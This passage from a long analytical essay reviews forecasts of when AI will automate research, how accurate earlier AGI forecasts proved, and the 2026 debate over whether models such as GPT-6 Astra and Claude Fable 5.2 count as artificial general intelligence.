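| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
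| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes a statement that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

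The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several depend on data from one company and some on staff reports that METR itself considered very weak evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the redacted METR report "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

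The earliest date, February 2027, also comes from a model that the new evidence had just contradicted. In August, the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence is a sound update if the model's structure is right and an unlikely outcome occurred, but if the structure is wrong, the remaining runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations for the error, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

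The result also depends on where the true pace falls in METR's wide range. At the low end, 1.3 times the historical pace, AI would be speeding progress up by a factor of only 1.24 if it caused 80% of the increase. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Zvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds sharply in November should have done so months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an earlier pilot study of a larger acceleration, in which six years of progress would take two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. A doubling at one company is a smaller acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile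 with great confidence that nothing like the larger one will happen.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). This miss proves little on its own, since events with an 8.6% chance should sometimes happen, but others followed. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially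 underestimating progress.

Specialists who follow the field daily have made similar errors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises its author's earlier expectation that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now estimates about 20 times. It puts time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's, so the mistake was about the kind of work on which AI would improve most.

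Forecasts err in both directions. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the expected date moved later for 15 of them. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate benchmark scores therefore doesn't justify moving every AGI date earlier, particularly when the definition of AGI includes reliable work or physical skill.

*AI 2027* is unusual in making detailed predictions that people can check year by year, but its title is misleading about what the group believed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication, but the scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

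The scenario's early predictions held up well. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality about one month behind in September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own grading, which put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months. Second Thoughts points out that the 65% is an average that mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift was at only 17% of its predicted value. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80%, and it later overtook the prediction.

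By November, the forecasters had changed their assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using company records from about the same time, found that the scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI can do with 80% success was more than 100 times too high. Both findings can be right, because AI could speed up a skilled research team considerably while still needing frequent help, though that is not how the acceleration comes about in the scenario.

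### How much weight to give the answers

Pooling many opinions partly cancels out individual mistakes if they are independent, but not mistakes that everyone shares. AI Impacts had 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence, enough to make the average quite precise, but changing the format still moved the result by 17 years. A larger sample would have measured the effect of the format more accurately but would not have removed it.

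Selection is another shared source of error. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. These staff have seen unreleased models, but they also have money and reputation at stake. The 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests little response bias among the groups AI Impacts could compare, but the comparison didn't cover people who no longer publish. Mother Jones describes the forecasters who expect the fastest progress as a small, closely connected group, so their similar dates should not count as several independent estimates.

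Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks prominent individuals and finds that they moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. They could be responding sensibly to the same news, but the pattern suggests that the next few model releases could move the dates again.

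The polls measure changes in opinion reasonably well. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all of its questions have stayed the same since 2016, and the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was clear even among respondents who received the same question format. In 2023, respondents given the format that produces later dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, less than the 2022 figure of 37 years for both formats combined. This suggests that researchers had changed their minds, though their new dates may be no more accurate.

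The forecasts span a wide range of dates. In 2023, the average curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty, so a wide range would remain even if the experts settled all their disagreements. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and similarly concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that no group is reliable enough to rule it in or out.

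Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. People who forecast a date for AGI have had no such feedback, so they have to rely on short-term questions instead. One of these may soon be settled, since Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. A good forecasting record on other subjects is not a dependable guide to accuracy on AI. Superforecasters, who earned the name largely on geopolitical questions, were less accurate than the experts in forecasting AI's performance at the mathematics olympiad.

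## Arguments over whether present systems are general

In September 2026 two executives who had been forecasting AGI said it had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived".

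Neither man gave a definition, but Brockman's other remarks suggest one. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year he described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that at the Astra briefing he stressed that the model could operate a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

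Under that definition, OpenAI's own results count against the claim. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Inside OpenAI, agents working alone still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A system that could do almost any computer task should do better, although these figures don't show how a typical office worker would score.

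Brockman also claimed less than the headlines implied. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard. When a journalist asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

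Huang has used the term loosely. In an earlier interview he said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that shortly before the September post he had said AGI does not matter. The post also advertised the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, which is a reason to seek independent evidence but does not make his claim false.

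### The case from human limits

A stronger version of the claim comes from four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson explains that they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance within them. Their argument has four steps:

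1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person is free of error or able to do every cognitive task, so general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universal mastery.
3. We recognise general intelligence in people from what they do, and demand more evidence for stronger claims about them.
4. Language models now provide the same kinds of evidence, so we should reach the same conclusion about them.

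The four academics sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They hold that frontier models have already passed these two tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any people achieve it.

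The second step is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to match every human ability at once. But it shows only that a general intelligence can lack some abilities, and others may still be essential. A historian who could never learn anything new would have a much more serious gap than one who knows no chemistry but could take a course in it, even if both knew the same amount today.

The fourth step again raises the problem of construct validity, because a model that wins an olympiad medal may lack the ordinary abilities that a teenager with the same medal would have.

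Passing as human in conversation is also weak evidence of general intelligence. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. A model cannot be more human than a human, so the judges must have relied on cues that it imitated well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus note in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Eugene Goostman, a much simpler program, reportedly passed such a test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

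They also accuse Chen's team of weakening the term, which they say originally meant robust, flexible competence in new conditions. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was largely about replacing people in industry and war, so economic definitions are not simply a later corruption. Whether models cope with new conditions matters more, because the answer does not depend on who used the term first.

### Learning that lasts

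Critics say that language models are limited in much the same way as the historian who cannot learn. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, and Astra seems to share the weakness. The consultancy Forrester argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra is an early form of AGI, but even its analysts accept that Astra's learning lasts for only one session, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. In an example from Huxiu, Astra invented its own notation to deal with unfamiliar environments, but the notation did not carry over to later tasks.

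The best reply is that people can lose this ability and remain intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, so it would be odd to call his intelligence narrow. A model that starts each session with extensive knowledge and reasons well throughout may be in a similar position.

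The reply rebuts the claim that a system without lasting memory cannot be intelligent at all. It gives weaker support to the claim that such a system could replace workers, because Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. A worker who has to be taught the filing system again every morning is not equivalent to an ordinary clerk. Saved notes may solve that problem, but a clerk also gets better at the job in ways that nobody writes down.

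To test whether a system learns on the job, researchers could give it the same work for three months, correct its mistakes in the first week and count how many it repeats in the last. Whether AGI requires such learning, however, depends on the definition chosen. OpenAI's Charter does not mention learning, while Chollet's definition is almost entirely about it. Brockman can't easily use the Charter's omission to argue that AGI doesn't require learning, because in an interview that Diario TI describes, he emphasised a system's behaviour and its ability to learn and adapt.

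### Failures on easy tasks

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures matter because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones. Someone who can prove a theorem, for example, can almost certainly count the letters in a word. If a model can do the first and not the second, it probably has a different kind of competence from a person's, and its successes at hard tasks are a poorer guide to what else it can do.

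Newer models have often solved the easy problems that earlier models failed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from 2025, recounts that Marcus published a set of easy problems in January 2020 that GPT-2 got wrong. Two years later, GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those within about a year. Some of the problems may have entered the training data, but that is unlikely to explain such broad improvement.

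Chen and colleagues reply that people also make strange mistakes, including false memories and systematic biases, and are still considered intelligent. Walsh's prediction is also easy to fulfil, since a search through unlimited tasks will find a weakness in almost any mind. A random sample of ordinary tasks would be more informative, because it would show how often a user encounters such failures.

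Test results can lead observers to overestimate or underestimate a test-taker's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. It also warns that a capable test-taker can seem unintelligent because the procedure is unfamiliar or the material is hard to perceive.

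Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the horse is the better comparison. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and then did the same with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. They also cite a 2025 comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same verdict, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give a confident verdict even if the input indicated that the matter was uncertain.

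This evidence is useful, but it undermines part of their own argument. They say that similar behaviour provides no insight into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence. Yet researchers found the difference in this case by looking at behaviour in more varied conditions. If a different process matters in practice, it should lead to different results somewhere, and researchers can test for them. Evidence can therefore settle most of this dispute, but not whether a system that matched people everywhere, including in its failures, would also have to reach its answers in the same way to count as general.

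### Bodies and other people

The newer definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive skill can be separated from physical and social skill. A child learns what "fragile" means partly by breaking things, and what a promise is by being let down. On this view, a definition that excludes physical and social work, such as plumbing and childcare, also excludes part of how people come to understand anything.

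Chen and colleagues answer with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in later life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They argue that his disability did not make him less intelligent, so general intelligence does not require motor ability. They also note that an octopus can control eight arms independently, a skill nobody expects people to have.

The Hawking example answers a weaker objection than Mitchell's. Hawking had an active childhood and lived among other people all his life, so his case shows that a mind can function without movement once it has developed, but not that it can develop without a body. Language models are better evidence on that point, since they acquired much physical and social knowledge from text and images alone.

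Evidence can settle how much present systems still lack. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind with the rent, granted leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. These look like failures of social and practical judgement, which Mitchell's argument would predict. But many shops with human managers lose money at first, so a fair test would need several shops run by AI and several run by people.

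Whether a system must do physical work to count as AGI is a separate question of definition, so no experiment can settle it. If a definition requires physical work such as plumbing, it excludes a language model, however well the model reasons.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and others later called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that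 they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

Part of this argument is a prediction that a system without a grasp of meaning will fail when it faces a truly new problem. Results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against that prediction. Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, though only with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Present models have also had much more to learn from than the octopus. Their training data includes many descriptions of bears and sticks and, for many models, images. Reinforcement learning has also given them feedback on whether their code runs.

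Someone can accept that a model solves new problems and still deny that it understands them. Vannacci (2026) defends a version of this position in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. He argues that we credit people with understanding because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do by the statistical prediction of words. On his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that this known mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

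No machine could meet that standard, because every machine's behaviour has a mechanism that accounts for it. People would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained every step between a question and a spoken answer, yet they would still understand the question. Knowing that a model predicts words explains little about how it designs a working program. Bergen says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

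Sam Altman responded to the argument that language models are "stochastic parrots" with "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Notes from the Circus quotes this as an example of the belief that a mind is defined by what it does. Tests cannot settle the disagreement, because only people who hold that belief will accept enough good behaviour as understanding. Performance-based definitions of AGI avoid the problem by not requiring understanding, which is one reason Google DeepMind's levels concern what a system does.

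### Whether any intelligence is general

Alison Gopnik holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, which would make the dispute pointless. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we cannot conceive of.

The usual evidence on the other side is the general factor in human test scores. Notes from the Circus accepts that the scores correlate but denies that this reveals a single quantity in each person. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations appear if separate abilities help one another to develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more mathematics from the textbook, so the two scores rise together without any common source.

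Legg and Hutter's formula does not help either, because it depends on the choice of a reference machine. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with an unfavourable choice, a policy of doing nothing can score as almost the most intelligent possible. LeCun's point therefore has some mathematical support, because any ranking of minds depends on the problems they will face.

Chen and colleagues avoid this objection by claiming only that current models are generally intelligent "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence". If people merely have a wide collection of abilities, a machine with an equally wide collection is as general as they are. The objection also settles less of the dispute than it seems to. If "general" has no meaning, it is equally empty to say that AGI has or has not arrived, but one can still ask whether a system can do an accountant's job.

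This objection depends almost entirely on definition. Evidence could settle only Gopnik's more specific claim that improving some abilities makes others worse.

### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to the AGI conference series, compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The list begins with Turing's imitation game and includes Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must originate something its designers cannot explain from its design. Several tests go beyond text and cover robots, self-driving cars and autonomous scientific discovery.

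Diario TI reports that the comparison separates direct evaluations of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable test. The evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. This leaves open whether Astra is AGI, because its performance on tests it has not taken is unknown.

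A common mistake is to combine the best results of several models into a profile that no single system has. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Combining the two models' results would give misleading evidence about Astra, though it may give fair evidence about what a company could do with all its models together.

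Counting passed tests would not have settled the matter either, because the people who proposed the tests have different ideas of intelligence, and some tests measure what others consider irrelevant. Someone who thinks AGI needs a body will care about the coffee test, while Chen and colleagues would ignore it.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, goes further than the AGI Society. She told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer either yes or no.

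Forrester, by contrast, chose a definition. A system at its first stage, "competent AGI", works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and identifies gaps in its own knowledge, though it cannot reliably fill them. Astra may well fit this description. But under most definitions, a system that works in one domain is narrow, and the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs close supervision. Forrester and the AGI Society therefore disagree mostly about whether to call such a system AGI.

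### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The AGI Society's list also includes a test with a deadline. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet with each other in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The table groups the tasks in the order the bet lists them.

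| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

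They left out physical tasks so the result would not depend on progress in robotics. One system need not do everything, but ten separate systems would not count. The judges may allow some tailoring, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, an ordinary gambler would need to be at least 91% sure of success to take Brundage's side.

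The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the hardest group to pass. Hardly any person could write a prize-winning book and also make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so requiring a pass for general intelligence would be as unfair as the demands that Chen and colleagues reject. Marcus and Brundage treat a pass as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it, and do not say what a fail would prove.

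This limits what Marcus' assessment can show. On 6 September 2026 he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Failing only the hardest tasks would be weak evidence about whether Astra is general, but a system that passes at most two must also fail at least two of the four tasks that Marcus and Brundage expect of ordinary adults. That would be a much more serious gap, if the estimate is right. It is one man's judgement, made three days after Astra's launch, while the bet gives judges months and allows tailoring. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematics task, but the proposed standard for that task is success on 20 papers out of 20.

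### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, took a middle position in November 2026 after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes dealing with people and the physical world, and therefore most actual jobs. Based on the tasks he describes, he calls the model "almost" AGI by this definition, or "Jagged AGI".

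| Task | What Fable 5.2 did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small USB keyboard into a games console | Worked out how to control the keys without public instructions and wrote six games | Nothing reported |
| Launch a business that makes $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month | Screened 22 ideas and built a demonstration from the public agendas of 201 local governments | Some of the infrastructure it relied on did not exist yet |
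| Recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Built a site covering 35 major works, with no major errors found | The first version was dull and the second childish |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | Found a question and data, and wrote the paper | 182 pages long, with plans it never properly preregistered |

The research project shows both strengths and weaknesses. Fable estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not change to match, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first read, that the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the model responded to every criticism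 by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. It also wrote some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, which defeats the purpose of preregistration. No person has fully checked the findings.

The business is harder to assess because Mollick stopped the experiment before launch, worried that customers would pay without getting something of quality. The demonstration is therefore evidence only about planning a business. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but the model's estimate of its chance of success was only 20–40%.

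Mollick ran these informal trials alone. He chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself, and didn't have human experts attempt the same tasks. The trials are useful because they are varied and because he describes the failures, which were rarely factual errors. The model tended to miss that a website was joyless or a paper far too long, but it could fix such problems within minutes once he pointed them out. Mollick is unsure whether the model lacks taste or he failed to say what he wanted. A human designer might also need two rounds of comments, but would probably already know that a course meant to be fun should not be a series of tests.

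"Jagged AGI" can describe two different profiles. A system might match experts at 80% of tasks and fail at the rest, or it might do most of every task well and fail at some part of each. Mollick's definition requires only "most" tasks, so the first system would simply be AGI. Fable seems closer to the second. A firm could give the first system 80% of its work and keep people for the rest, but with the second it would need a person on every project to notice what the system had missed. That person might need only an hour for a project that once took months, so the second system could still be more valuable, though it would remain an assistant by the standard of OpenAI's Charter.

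The position is reasonable if "jagged" is part of the claim. Readers who ignore that word will take "almost AGI" to mean that a little more of the same progress will produce AGI. Mollick's trials don't show that, because they cover one model at one point in time.

### Why disagreement can grow near the threshold

In the interview described by Diario TI, Brockman said that OpenAI had once imagined a moment when everyone would agree that AGI existed, and that no such moment had come. Huxiu goes further and concludes that AGI has not arrived, since people would have stopped arguing about it if a system had crossed the threshold.

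People may argue most about whether AGI has been reached when it is close, because it has no clear boundary. Similarly, passengers driving to a town all agree that they haven't arrived when they are a hundred kilometres away. As they get close, one counts the first scattered houses as the town, while another waits for the main square. They might agree again once they reach the centre.

In 2019, it made no practical difference whether AGI meant matching an average adult or matching the best experts, because language models did neither across a wide range of tasks. The choice of definition matters once a model beats the average adult at many tasks but falls short of experts at others. People who had never noticed that their definitions differed then disagree about whether such a model is AGI.

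On this account, widespread disagreement is a sign that systems are near the boundary of AGI. People would argue both before a system crossed it and for some time afterward, so the disagreement doesn't show that AGI has arrived or, as Huxiu infers, that it hasn't. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of closeness, because companies with something to sell can start an argument even when systems are far from the boundary.

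Some people also have different standards for general intelligence. Better performance on a computer will not satisfy someone who requires a system to do physical work, and no performance will satisfy someone who thinks understanding takes more than behaviour.
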